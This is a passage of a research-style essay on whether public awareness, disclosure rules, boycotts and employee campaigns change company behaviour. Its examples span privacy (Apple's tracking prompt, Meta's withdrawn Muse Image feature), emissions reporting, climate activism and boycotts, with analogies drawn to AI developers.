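Some legal scholars deny that there is a privacy paradox. Daniel Solove argues that researchers have confused people's general attitudes with their decisions in particular situations. Someone can value privacy and still see little risk in giving a shop their address. In *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, Cofone (2026) adds that people often can't tell what a company will do with their data, so they have no clear risk to weigh against the benefit.

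Cofone tested this by offering 357 Americans a choice of Starbucks vouchers. One was worth $5. The other was worth $7, but anyone who took it agreed to let a website publish their name and favourite drink. People could choose at once or wait a week for more details about the website. In two of the three groups, either choosing at once or waiting reduced the value of both vouchers by $1.

| Group | Chose privacy at once | Chose disclosure at once | Waited |
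|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | 25% | 53% | 22% |
| Waiting cost $1 | 20% | 65% | 14% |
| Choosing at once cost $1 | 10% | 29% | 61% |

People who fear giving in to temptation would be expected to pay to commit early, whereas people who are unsure of the risk would be expected to pay to wait. In the experiment, 12 people (10%) paid to commit to privacy and 17 (14%) paid to wait, numbers so small that the difference could easily be chance. Cofone puts more weight on the 61% who waited when choosing at once cost a dollar, but they may have just wanted the dollar. The experiment does suggest that many people care about privacy. When both choosing at once and waiting were free, nearly a third of those who chose at once gave up $2 to keep a coffee order off a website.

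Others may want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to. In *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, Draper and Turow consider this resignation a rational response and argue that routine corporate practices encourage it.

For *The Tradeoff Fallacy*, Turow, Hennessy and Draper surveyed 1,506 American internet users in 2015. Of these, 43% would let a supermarket collect data on their purchases in return for discounts, but only 21% accepted that kind of trade in principle. Among those who would accept the discounts, 57% were resigned to losing control of their data. But about the same share of the whole sample was resigned, and the researchers found no statistical link between resignation and accepting the discounts. So although many people who give up their data feel resigned, resignation may not be a good explanation of why they do it.

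People who knew more about marketers' practices were more likely to be resigned and more likely to take the discount. The survey can't show that knowledge caused either, but the correlation is a bad sign for any campaign that explains how an industry works without giving people a way to act on what they learn.

Resignation has since risen from 58% in 2015 to 74% in 2022, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Americans Don't Understand What Companies Can Do With Their Personal Data*. Facebook funded the 2022 survey of 2,014 adults with an unrestricted grant. *Americans Can't Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data* (Turow, Lelkes and colleagues, 2023) reports that 80% felt they had little control over what marketers could learn about them, and 82% did not know that the main US health privacy law allows exercise and fertility apps to sell users' data to marketers. In an interview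 with the University of Sydney, Draper warned that feeling powerless can discourage both individual and collective action.

### Encryption after Snowden

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists documents about the agency's mass surveillance. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2015, 87% of US adults had heard of the surveillance programmes, but only 30% had taken at least one step to hide information from the government.

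Technology companies did more. In October 2013, the Washington Post reported that the NSA was copying data from the private links between Google's data centres and between Yahoo's. Google had already sped up its plans to encrypt those links, and Yahoo and Microsoft announced similar plans before the end of the year. In 2014, Apple released iPhone software with encryption that Apple could not unlock. Facebook's WhatsApp finished extending end-to-end encryption to its billion users in 2016, so that only the sender and the recipient could read a message.

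The companies had commercial reasons to act. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, estimated in August 2013 that American cloud providers could lose $22–35 billion over three years as foreign customers went elsewhere. Google's engineers were also furious that their own government had tapped the company's network. These engineers and the technical staff of large customers most needed to understand the documents, and they already knew the risks of an unencrypted link.

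Most of this encryption did little to restrict the companies' business, because it protected data from outsiders but still let the companies use it. Google kept scanning Gmail messages to choose advertisements until 2017. WhatsApp's encryption was more restrictive because it also stopped Facebook from reading users' messages, but WhatsApp did not depend on advertising, and its founders had long wanted stronger privacy.

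### Facebook after Cambridge Analytica

The next big privacy scandal began in March 2018, when newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. Facebook later put the number at up to 87 million. About 270,000 people had installed a personality quiz that Facebook allowed to collect their friends' data too, so each installation exposed an average of about 320 people. Facebook had already cut off most of this access to friends' data by 2015.

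Many users reacted, at least for a while. When Pew surveyed American Facebook users a few months later, 42% said they had taken a break of several weeks or more during the past year, and 26% said they had deleted the app from their phones. But deleting the app does not close the account, and Facebook's monthly users worldwide rose from 2.20 billion in March 2018 to 2.32 billion in December. Its revenue for the year rose 37% to $55.8 billion.

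Facebook's daily users in Europe fell from 282 million to 278 million but were back at 282 million by the end of the year. Even that dip may have had another cause, because Facebook blamed it on the EU's new data protection law, which took effect in May.

Regulators and courts cost Facebook far more. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) fined it $5 billion in 2019, the Securities and Exchange Commission fined it $100 million, and the company later paid $725 million to settle a class action by users. Britain's data regulator could fine it only £500,000, the maximum under the law in force at the time of the breach. Public anger probably made officials keener to act, but the FTC was able to impose such a large fine because it said Facebook had violated a 2012 privacy order.

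The $5 billion fine was equal to about 33 days of Facebook's 2018 revenue. The settlement also required a privacy committee on the board and regular compliance certificates from Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive. Two of the five commissioners voted against it, including Rohit Chopra, who objected that it did not change the advertising business that had encouraged the violations. Facebook restricted outside apps' access to data after the scandal, but it kept collecting data to target its own advertisements.

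### Apple's tracking prompt

In April 2021 Apple did more to limit that collection than the scandal had, when it began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Users could choose "Ask App Not to Track" or "Allow". Unless they chose "Allow", the app could not read the phone's advertising identifier, a code that lets companies match one person's activity across different apps.

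In the first two weeks, only about 4% of American users and 12% of users worldwide allowed tracking, according to Flurry, an analytics company. By early 2025, the worldwide average had risen to about 35%, according to Adjust, which measures app advertising. Some of that increase may come from differences in how the two companies count users, but most people refused by either count.

In February 2022 Meta (formerly Facebook) told investors that Apple's changes would cost it about $10 billion in revenue that year, twice the FTC's fine and about 8% of its 2021 revenue. Meta was campaigning against the prompt and had a reason to emphasise the damage, but its revenue did fall slightly in 2022, its first annual decline since going public. A weak advertising market and competition from TikTok also contributed.

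By May 2021, Apple had made it easier to refuse tracking. The people who refused that month knew little more about data brokers than they had in April. Previously, anyone who wanted to limit tracking had to find a setting, and anyone who wanted to know what an app did with their data had to read its privacy policy. Turow and colleagues cite a 2012 estimate that reading every policy a person encountered online would take 25 days a year. Apple replaced this with one question that people could answer in a second when an app requested permission to track them.

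The default also changed, and earlier research shows how much that can matter. In an experiment that Cofone describes, people wanted over five times as much money to make private information public as they would pay to stop its release, compared with a usual ratio of about three for other goods. People therefore seem to value privacy much more when they already have it.

Users also lost nothing by refusing to be tracked, because Apple's rules barred apps from withholding features from those who refused. The prompt applied to every app, so Facebook could not lose users to a rival that had kept tracking. Apple thereby reduced what any one company could gain by not giving way.

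But Apple imposed this rule, not the public, and could do so because it controls the iPhone. Years of public concern had made privacy a useful selling point for Apple, which is probably the main way awareness contributed. Apple also sells advertising, and competition authorities have questioned whether it held itself to the same standards. In March 2025 France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million. It accepted the aim of the prompt but found that Apple's implementation was neither necessary nor proportionate.

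The effect on Meta did not last, either. The company rebuilt its advertising systems to rely less on tracking individuals, partly by using AI, and its revenue rose by 16% in 2023. Some apps also got round the rule. Konrad Kollnig and colleagues compared 1,759 iPhone apps before and after the change and found that some still identified phones by combining technical details about them, a method called fingerprinting.

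### Privacy labels and cookie notices

Apple had also tried informing people without asking them to decide anything. From December 2020 it required every app in its store to carry a privacy label, and Google introduced a similar label in 2022. The idea came partly from food labels, and Turow and colleagues trace it to a one-page summary that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University designed in 2009.

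App privacy labels are often wrong. Developers fill them in themselves, and Apple and Google cannot easily check them. About a fifth of the apps that Kollnig and colleagues studied were labeled as collecting no data, but 80% of those contained at least one tracking library (ready-made code that can send data to another company), and 69% contacted a known tracking company as soon as someone opened them. In 2023 the Mozilla Foundation compared Google's labels with the privacy policies of 40 popular apps and found discrepancies in nearly 80%.

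It is less clear whether anyone uses the privacy labels. Shikun Zhang and colleagues interviewed 24 iPhone users in 2022 and found that many had never noticed the labels or misunderstood the terms in them. But Bo Bian, Xinchen Ma and Huan Tang found that downloads of iPhone apps fell relative to the Android versions after the labels appeared, so at least some people seem to have responded.

Openness about data can also help whoever is asking for it. *Insights from an experiment crowdsourcing data from thousands of US Amazon users* (2024) found that people were more willing to share their data when they were shown it first. The requests came from researchers, whom participants may have trusted more than a company. But an AI developer could also find that clear explanations bring in more training data, and some users would be right to agree to share theirs.

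Cookie notices ask people to choose, but usually in a way that favours the website, whereas Apple's prompt gave both answers equal prominence. Midas Nouwens and colleagues examined the consent pop-ups on popular British websites in 2020 and found that only 12% met minimum legal requirements. In an accompanying experiment, removing the "reject all" button from the first screen raised consent by 22–23 percentage points.

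Clicking "reject" often fails to stop tracking. In a 2024 study of about 97,000 websites popular in the EU, Ahmed Bouhoula and colleagues found that 65% of those offering a way to refuse cookies probably collected data after the visitor refused. Visitors have no practical way to notice this, so they can't punish the websites that do it.

Lawmakers have started to move the choice from the website to the browser. A California law signed in October 2025 will require browsers, from January 2027, to offer a setting that lets users tell every website not to sell or share their data. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a similar signal and a requirement to let people refuse cookies in one click. Like Apple's prompt, both signals would let one decision cover many companies, but users would still have to turn on the Californian one.

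### When objections changed an AI product

On 7 July 2026 Meta launched Muse Image, the first image generator from the division that builds its most advanced AI. Users could tag any adult's public Instagram account to put that person in an AI-generated picture. According to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026), Instagram did not notify people when somebody used their likeness, and anyone who objected had to opt out.

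Fortune (2026) reported that many Instagram users were outraged. The actor Hannah Einbinder told followers that Meta had switched the feature on automatically and urged them to turn it off. On 9 July SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, gave its members the same advice. The talent agency CAA demanded that Meta get people's consent first, and the campaign group Public Citizen called the feature an "egregious invasion" of privacy. Meta said the generator had protections against violent, sexual and defamatory images of real people. Alexandr Wang, who runs the division, told Axios that the company was thinking about what to do next.

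Meta withdrew the feature on 10 July, a little over three days after announcing it. In an update to *Introducing Muse Image* (2026), the company said it had meant to offer a creative tool and give people control over their public content, but had "heard the feedback that this feature missed the mark". SAG-AFTRA called the decision "the responsible thing to do", according to The Straits Times' *Meta scraps AI image feature amid privacy backlash* (2026).

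Meta removed a finished feature and said feedback was the reason, which is good evidence that public objections constrained a frontier developer. It is harder to say whose objections mattered. Three days is too short for lost users to show up in Meta's accounts, and Meta has not published figures. The company may have worried most about actors and influencers, whose posts bring people to Instagram, or about lawsuits over the use of their faces.

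The objectors only needed to know that strangers could use their photos unless they changed a setting, not how an image generator works. They could check this on their own phones. Meta also gave up little. It kept the model, more than 30 AI effects for Instagram Stories, and its plan to offer the model to advertisers. Its statement did not promise to ask permission first in future. PPC Land, an advertising trade publication, noted that the outdoor retailer REI had discovered only weeks earlier that Meta had enrolled it in an AI tool without its knowledge. The tool had altered a photo of a bicycle, and the deformed result ran as an advertisement for about a week.

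OpenAI reversed course even faster in 2025. Journalists found thousands of shared ChatGPT conversations in Google's search results, some of them very personal. Users had ticked a box that made the conversations searchable, apparently often without realising what it meant. OpenAI removed the option within days, saying it had created too many chances for people to share things by accident.

Companies have been less willing to give in to objections when the data was worth more to them. Anthropic had not previously trained its models on consumers' chats by default. In August 2025 it asked users to decide whether it could, with the switch already set to "on". It said the data would improve its models' safety and skills. Critics objected to the preset switch, but Anthropic went ahead.

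That October, Meta announced that it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose which ads they saw. The only way to opt out was to not use the assistant. Privacy groups asked the FTC to intervene, but Meta started in December as planned. It left out the EU, Britain and South Korea, where privacy law is stricter. Users in those places may not have understood the plan any better than Americans did, or objected to it more.

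## Climate literacy, emissions disclosure and company behaviour

Climate campaigners have tried to change companies by teaching people climate science, making companies publish their emissions, and organising employees and investors against them. People often call all three "raising awareness", even though publishing emissions can change a company's behaviour when hardly anyone reads the figures, and the public can understand climate science well without putting pressure on companies.

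### Does knowing more science make people worry more?

Many scientists used to assume that people ignored their warnings because they didn't understand them. Critics call this assumption the deficit model. It predicts that people who know more science will worry more about the climate.

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, tested this prediction on 1,540 American adults. They asked basic questions about physics and biology, such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms, and set fourteen word problems to measure how well people reason with numbers. Participants also rated the risk of climate change from 0 to 10. Those who scored better rated the risk slightly lower.

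Values mattered much more. People who favoured hierarchy and individual freedom rated the risk at 3.2 on average, while people who favoured equality and collective action rated it at 7.4. Greater scientific knowledge went with slightly more concern among the egalitarians and less among the individualists, so the gap was widest among those who knew the most. The pattern was the same for nuclear power.

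They suggest that people gain little from being right about the climate but can lose friends by disagreeing with them. Coworkers may avoid an oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who worries about global warming, and one worker's beliefs will not change the temperature. People who are good at science are also good at finding reasons to agree with their friends. The political scientist Arthur Lupia told *Science News* ("Climate skepticism not rooted in science illiteracy") that some of the most scientifically literate critics listen to experts only to come up with counterarguments.

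This is weaker evidence against climate education than it may seem. Scientific knowledge accounted for only about 1% of the differences in concern within each group, and general knowledge, such as facts about electrons, is different from knowing why carbon dioxide warms the planet. In a six-country survey reported by Jing Shi and colleagues in 2016, people who knew more about the causes of climate change were more concerned about it, even after allowing for their values. Michael Ranney and Dav Clark found that a 400-word explanation of the greenhouse effect made Americans, including conservatives, more likely to accept that the planet is warming.

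Sander van der Linden and colleagues reported that telling people how many climate scientists agree also strengthened their beliefs about climate change, which in turn increased their support for action. Kahan reanalysed the data and replied that people who saw the message supported action no more than people who didn't. So the right lesson can probably change what people believe about the climate, but its effect on their support for action is less clear.

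### From learning to acting

A long course may have more effect than a short message. Cordero, Centeno and Todd (2020), in *The role of climate change education on individual lifetime carbon emissions*, surveyed 104 people at least five years after they took a year-long climate course at San José State University in California. From the changes these graduates attributed to the course, such as buying a more efficient car, the researchers estimated that each had cut their emissions by 3.54 tons of carbon dioxide a year. The average Californian's emissions had fallen by 0.68 tons over a similar period, so the researchers credited the course with the remaining 2.86 tons.

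That estimate is probably too high. More than 500 students had taken the course, and those who didn't answer the survey may have changed less. If the course had no effect on them, the average saving per student was about 0.7 tons at most, even before subtracting the statewide fall. The graduates also reported their own behaviour, and nobody had surveyed them before the course.

Besides teaching the science, the course had students plan and run projects to cut emissions in their communities. Most of the changes they reported were private, like recycling, but one graduate had become a manager at Walmart and was trying to reduce waste there. In this way, education could influence a company years later through the people the company hires.

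More schooling may also change how people vote. Noam Angrist and colleagues used increases in compulsory schooling in European countries as a natural experiment and estimated that an extra year of education raised voting for green parties by about 35%. But a year at school teaches far more than climate science, so a week of text messages about AI is unlikely to have as large an effect.

Short climate messages have done little to get people to do things that take effort. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 of them on 59,440 people in 63 countries. For example, some participants read about climate change in their own region, and others wrote a letter to someone in a future generation. The most effective message for each outcome raised belief in climate change by 2.3 points out of 100, support for climate policies by 2.6 points,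 and willingness to share a climate fact on social media by 12.1%.

Participants could also have real trees planted by searching through pages of numbers, earning one tree for each page they finished. None of the messages increased the number of trees, and several seemed to reduce it. The messages that reduced it also took longest, so some people may have run out of patience. When the researchers adjusted for time, five messages increased planting. Belief already averaged about 86 out of 100, so the messages had limited room to raise it.

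Some climate education directs attention away from companies. The oil company BP first developed and promoted tools that tell people their personal carbon footprint. These tools make emissions look like the customer's responsibility, much as the US government's AI course teaches that the office worker is responsible for a statistic invented by a chatbot. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* compared many messages and found that telling people their footprint did not change their behaviour.

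### Making companies publish their emissions

In 2010 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began requiring large industrial sites to report their greenhouse gas emissions. More than 6,200 sites reported for the first year, and they produced about half of the country's emissions. The EPA didn't publish the figures until January 2012. *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) used this delay to help separate the effect of measuring emissions from the effect of publishing them. Canadian sites were a useful comparison because they had been disclosing their emissions since 2004.

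After their emissions data were published, American sites cut their emissions by 7.9% relative to Canadian sites. They made no significant cut while reporting only to the EPA, although Tomar had to estimate their pre-2010 emissions to check this.

Managers at other sites seem to have made the most use of the figures. Sites that emitted more than their peers for the same output later made larger cuts, and sites in the same industry became more alike in their emissions and methods. Companies that habitually looked up their rivals' financial reports also cut more than others. Tomar calls this benchmarking. For example, a manager who sees a similar cement works emitting less knows that lower emissions are possible.

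Fear of new laws seems to have given managers a reason to act on what they saw. The effect was larger where a site's senators favoured climate action. Tomar found no strong sign of pressure from investors, customers or the public. The greenhouse gas part of the EPA's main public database got just over 100,000 page views between January 2013 and June 2020, about 37 a day. But Tomar's emissions data end in 2013, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Can a Greenhouse Gas Disclosure Rule Lead to Emissions Reductions?* (2023) notes that investors have paid much more attention to climate change since then.

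Other research on the same programme does suggest that investors mattered. Only sites emitting more than 25,000 tons a year had to report, and Lavender Yang, Nicholas Muller and Pierre Jinghong Liang used this cutoff to study the programme's effect, a method they describe in the Niskanen Center's *Public disclosure affects emission rates at fossil fuel fired power plants*. They estimated that power plants in the programme cut their emission rates by 7%, and by more if a publicly traded company owned them. They also found that companies with plants on both sides of the cutoff shifted some emissions to the plants that didn't have to report.

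Britain has required listed companies to state total emissions in their annual reports since 2013. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar et al., 2021) compared these companies with listed companies elsewhere in Europe between 2009 and 2018. It used the audited figures that power stations and factories submit to the EU's carbon market. The British companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to the others, with no significant change in profit margins.

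Anyone could already have looked up each site in a public register and worked out which company owned it. The law only put each company's total in a document that investors read. Requiring frontier developers to do the same with facts now scattered across technical papers and blog posts might have some effect, even if it revealed nothing new.

The 8% is uncertain. An earlier analysis put the fall at 14–18%, so the result depends heavily on the method. Britain also introduced an extra carbon charge on power stations in 2013, and companies could have moved some emissions to sites outside Europe, where the researchers had no data. The cuts were also probably cheap. Downar and colleagues calculated that a typical company in their sample could cut its emissions by 10% for €10 million a year, even if each ton cut cost €100, a very high figure.

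### Who read the Toxics Release Inventory

The EPA had seen disclosure work before, with toxic chemicals. In 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later the US Congress passed a law requiring factories to report their releases of about 300 toxic chemicals. The EPA published the first results in 1989 as the Toxics Release Inventory. Reported releases of the chemicals that stayed on the list fell by about 45% between 1988 and 1999.

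James Hamilton found that listed companies in the US Toxics Release Inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day it came out. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their toxic releases by more than others in their industry.

Some managers acted even sooner. Monsanto's chief executive, Richard Mahoney, saw the company's totals in 1988 and promised to cut its toxic air emissions by 90%. Regulators used the inventory to choose 17 priority chemicals and asked the companies releasing them to cut emissions voluntarily.

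There is less evidence that neighbours responded. Environmental groups publicised the worst local polluters, but Linda Bui and Christopher Mayer found no effect on house prices in Massachusetts. Homebuyers may not have seen the figures, or may already have known which factories to avoid.

Some of the improvement existed only in the factories' reports. Factories estimated their own releases, and when Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton checked the reports against air monitor readings, the reported drops did not always match the measured ones. New pollution laws in the same period also account for some of the fall.

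### Amazon's employees and the Climate Pledge

In 2019, Amazon's office and technical staff already cared about climate change and knew things about the company that most customers didn't. In April, more than 8,000 of them signed an open letter asking for a company-wide climate plan. They objected in particular to Amazon's cloud business helping oil companies find and extract oil faster. In May, their proposal received about 30% of shareholder votes.

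In September the employees announced a walkout for the 20th. They wanted zero emissions by 2030, no cloud contracts that speed up oil extraction, and no money for politicians or lobbyists who deny climate change. On 19 September Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, announced the Climate Pledge, a promise to reach net zero emissions by 2040, along with an order for 100,000 electric vans. Thousands of employees still walked out the next day.

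The timing suggests that the campaign influenced the announcement. But Amazon had said in February that it would publish its carbon footprint and make half its shipments net zero by 2030, and an order for 100,000 vans usually takes more than ten days to arrange. The campaign probably led Amazon to make its promise earlier or make it stronger. Amazon did not adopt the 2030 date the employees wanted, and Bezos said it would keep working with energy companies.

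Amazon's emissions rose by a third, from about 51 million tons in 2019 to about 68 million in 2024. Its revenue more than doubled over the same period, so its emissions per dollar of revenue fell by roughly 40%. Amazon can fairly say that it became more efficient, though critics can reasonably object that warming depends on total emissions. In 2023 Amazon also dropped its separate goal for shipments, saying that the 2040 target covered them.

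In April 2020 Amazon fired two of the campaign's leaders, Emily Cunningham and Maren Costa, who had also criticised conditions in its warehouses during the pandemic. Amazon said they had repeatedly broken internal policies. Officials at the US labour board concluded that the firings were illegal retaliation, and Amazon settled the case in 2021. Employees can put more pressure on a company than most customers can, but they have more to lose, as campaigners inside AI companies have found.

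### Does divestment make capital more expensive?

Since about 2011, campaigners have persuaded many universities, pension funds and churches to sell their shares in fossil fuel companies. If enough investors refuse to hold a company's shares, the price should fall, and the company will have to offer investors a higher return to raise money. Economists call this return the cost of capital.

When ethical investors sell a company's shares, someone else usually buys them. Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen estimated that ethical investing had changed the cost of capital too little to affect companies' decisions. By their calculation, ethical investors would need to hold more than 80% of all investable wealth to change the cost of capital by more than 1%.

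Companies may find it harder to replace a bank. Daniel Green and Boris Vallee found that coal companies borrowed less and were more likely to close plants when their banks adopted policies against lending to coal. But Samuel Hartzmark and Kelly Shue found that heavily polluting companies tended to pollute more when their capital became more expensive. Cleaner equipment costs money now and pays off later, so a company short of money may delay buying it.

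Investors can also value a polluter less for purely financial reasons. *Governance Externalities of Climate Related Disclosures* cites research in which stock markets valued companies $212,000 lower for every extra thousand tons of carbon they disclosed. Some of that discount may reflect fear of future carbon taxes, in which case this pressure on companies would depend on politics.

A frontier developer that loses money could be more exposed to investor pressure than an oil company that pays for new wells out of its profits. OpenAI still depends on investors to cover its losses, so if they refused to provide new money, it would hurt the company far more than if they sold existing shares, unless other investors stepped in.

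### Climate pledges after politics changed

If companies cut emissions partly because they expected stricter laws, some should lose interest when such laws become less likely. Stricter laws quickly became less likely in the United States after Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025. In February 2026 the government withdrew its finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, which had been the legal basis for limiting emissions of these gases from vehicles. Carmakers no longer have to measure, control or report those emissions, according to EPA (2026). In September, EPA (2026) announced the repeal of most of the 2024 limits on power plant emissions and proposed to remove the rest.

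Banks' joint climate promises were the first to collapse. The six largest US banks left the UN-backed Net-Zero Banking Alliance in the weeks before Trump's inauguration, and the alliance shut down in October 2025. Republican officials had accused such alliances of breaking competition law. AI companies that agreed to slow down could face the same accusation, which is one reason they might want a government to order the slowdown.

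BP's retreat began before the election. In 2020 it promised to cut its oil and gas output by 40% by 2030. It lowered the target to 25% in 2023, when oil was very profitable, and abandoned it in February 2025 under pressure from shareholders who wanted higher returns.

Most companies did not publicly give up their pledges. The accounting firm PwC reported in 2025 that 84% of the companies it studied were keeping or strengthening their climate commitments. But the companies had supplied that information in 2024, and keeping a pledge for 2040 required very little of them in 2025. Microsoft still aimed to remove more carbon than it emits by 2030, even though it reported that its emissions had risen by about 23% since 2020, largely because of its AI and cloud businesses.

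The disclosure programme that Tomar studied is also at risk. In September 2025 the EPA proposed to end reporting for 46 kinds of source, and it later moved the deadline for companies' 2025 figures from March to 30 October 2026, according to its *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026). Chemnick (2026), in *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement*, reported that the programme covered about 8,200 large emitters and that the agency expected to finalise the repeal by October.

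Many oil and gas companies asked the EPA to keep the programme. But *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data* (Santarsiero, 2026) shows from public records that the industry was privately pushing to weaken a new rule on how to measure methane. One consultant had predicted that some companies' reported methane would rise fourfold to tenfold under the rule. At a trade meeting in 2023, an energy analyst called it a "major PR headache" and wondered how companies would explain the figures to investors. The industry apparently accepted disclosure as long as reported emissions stayed low. AI companies would have a similar reason to support safety reports while arguing over which tests to include.

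### A ton of carbon and a dangerous model

Climate change and the risks attributed to advanced AI are both mostly future harms to other people. If Kahan and colleagues are right, people will tend to believe what their friends believe about such harms, and teaching them more could divide them further. So far, Americans are much less divided by party over AI than over climate change, so teaching people about AI may still persuade some in both parties.

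Carbon dioxide emissions are much easier to compare between companies than the dangers of AI models. A ton from a cement works does the same damage to the climate as a ton from a power station, so a manager can easily see which company is doing better. AI danger has no such common unit, but developers could still publish narrower figures, such as how often a model helps with a simulated cyberattack or how many people worked on safety testing. However, a careful developer might see from these figures that its rivals do less safety work, and reduce its own. Some American factories had a reason to copy their cleaner peers because they expected Congress to act.

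Late pressure also achieves more against a polluter than against an AI company. An oil company that gives way ten years late still prevents some of the damage. Researchers who worry about losing control of advanced AI think that a single model could do irreversible harm, so pressure after its release would be too late. But outsiders won't have to wait until 2040 to find out whether an AI company kept a promise about its next model.

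## Studies comparing many boycotts, protests and disputes over AI

People remember campaigns that changed a company, such as the one by Amazon's employees, better than campaigns that achieved nothing. So researchers have to study many campaigns, including forgotten ones, to find out how often companies make concessions.

### Publicity matters more than lost sales

Brayden King, a management professor at Northwestern University, studied American boycotts that national newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011) counts 133 boycotts of 177 companies and says about a quarter won a concession. In 2001, for example, Jesse Jackson's organisation boycotted Toyota over an advertisement that showed a Black man with a gold Toyota logo on his tooth. King's *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (2011) reports that Toyota withdrew the advertisement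 and announced plans to raise its spending with minority businesses by 35%. The success rate for boycotts in general is probably lower than a quarter, because newspapers ignore many of those with little chance of success.

Most of these companies gave way for reasons other than lost customers. King explains in the Institute for Policy Research's *Do Boycotts Work?* that a typical boycott has little effect on sales, partly because the people boycotting may not be customers. For example, animal rights activists who boycott KFC bought little fried chicken before the boycott. The people most worried about AI may also not be paying for a chatbot.

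Media coverage was a better predictor of success. King's *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008) found that companies were more likely to concede when a boycott got a lot of coverage, especially if their reputation had recently declined. According to the Kellogg School, boycotts of companies near the top of *Fortune*'s "Most Admired" list got 4.4 times as much coverage as boycotts of unranked companies. King advises admired companies to concede early.

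King and Sarah Soule found a similar pattern in 342 protests against American companies between 1962 and 1990. In the 26 trading days around a protest, the company's shares fell by about 1% more than market movements would predict. The fall was 0.4% when protests that coincided with other company news were left out. A drop that small seldom threatens a company, but it may bother managers whose pay depends on the share price.

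*BYU study*, from BYU News, reports that neither larger protests nor added boycotts produced larger falls in share prices. Longer newspaper articles were associated with larger falls, about 0.1 percentage points for each extra paragraph in the *New York Times*. Shares also fell about four to six percentage points more when a protest concerned workers or consumers than when it concerned most other subjects, though these estimates are imprecise. If investors still react this way, a protest about how a chatbot treats its users should worry them more than one about the future of humanity.

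Boycotts may be less effective now because there are so many of them. UT News' *The Emerging Downside of Consumer Boycotts* (2017) reports that the six largest US newspapers mentioned only 213 boycotts between 1990 and 2007, while a single campaign against Donald Trump targeted more than 50 companies in about 200 days. King suggested in 2017 that companies might do better to wait for the public to move on.

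### Goya's beans and Bud Light

Heavy coverage of a boycott doesn't guarantee that customers will leave. In July 2020 Robert Unanue, the chief executive of the Latin food company Goya, praised President Trump at the White House, and many Latino leaders called for a boycott. Trump's supporters responded with a "buycott", urging people to buy Goya. According to Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company's Bottom Line?* (2023), news outlets ran more than 1,500 stories with Goya in the headline, and only 18 of them mentioned the buycott.

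*Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (Liaukonyte, Tuchman and Zhu, 2022) used shopping records from 33,486 households to study what people bought during the Goya boycott. Goya's sales rose by 22%, and by 56% in heavily Republican counties, but the increase disappeared within three weeks. SciTechDaily reports that a modest boycott effect lasted up to eight weeks in heavily Democratic counties. Latino customers, the company's most valuable, bought as much as before.

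Only about 7% of American households regularly bought Goya products and could therefore boycott them, while any shopper could join the buycott. Regular customers also had trouble replacing some of the products. Liaukonyte told MPR News in *Bud Light sales dip after trans promotion* (2023) that the boycott hurt sales of Goya's beans, which have close substitutes, more than sales of its adobo seasoning.

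The boycott of Bud Light lasted much longer. In April 2023 the brand worked with a transgender influencer on a social media post, and conservatives stopped buying the beer. *Lessons from the Bud Light Boycott, One Year Later* (Liaukonyte, Tuchman and Zhu, 2024) found that sales fell by 28% over the next three months. Sales in early 2024 were still 28% lower than a year earlier, according to the brewing magazine Brauwelt, and the boycott had cost the brand's owner more than $1 billion in revenue in 2023.

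Bud Light was easy to replace because drinkers could order another light beer and barely notice the difference. It also had many customers on both sides of American politics, so it could hardly please one side without offending the other. Visibility may also have helped the boycott, since friends can see which beer someone orders. With Goya, as Anna Tuchman pointed out, nobody knows which brand of beans a family buys.

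*Study finds consumers usually ignore attempts to make retailers behave*, from the Tippie College of Business, describes research in which shoppers usually went back to their normal habits within a few months. Bud Light and Target were exceptions. Target reduced some of its merchandise under pressure from anti-LGBTQ groups, and many shoppers who support LGBTQ rights then stopped shopping there. A company that gives in to one group of campaigners can therefore lose customers who support the other side.

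Customers can also leave without an organised boycott. *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales* (Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Tesla would have sold 1–1.26 million more vehicles in the United States between October 2022 and April 2025 without Elon Musk's political activities. Its sales would have been 67–83% higher over the whole period, and about 150% higher in early 2025, according to Axios' *Musk's political foray cost Tesla huge sales, Yale study finds* (2025). The effect probably grew because Musk kept making political news, whereas Unanue's remarks were soon forgotten.

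Customers who stopped buying Bud Light or Teslas were mostly reacting to which political side the company or its chief executive seemed to be on, and they didn't need to know anything about brewing or batteries to do so.

### How researchers chose 43 disputes over AI

Boycotts of beans and beer may be a poor guide to disputes over AI, because many people with a complaint about an AI system never chose to use it. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) compared 43 disputes in which people made demands of those responsible for AI systems. The challengers included individuals, campaign groups, employees and regulators.

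Pi and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, for words such as "protest", "lawsuit" and "strike". They added cases from news reports and two earlier studies, for a total of 87 candidates. They kept a dispute only if identifiable people had made specific demands of an identifiable target, which ruled out manifestos and general complaints online. They stopped adding disputes when they learned nothing new from further cases about who complained, how institutions responded or what happened.

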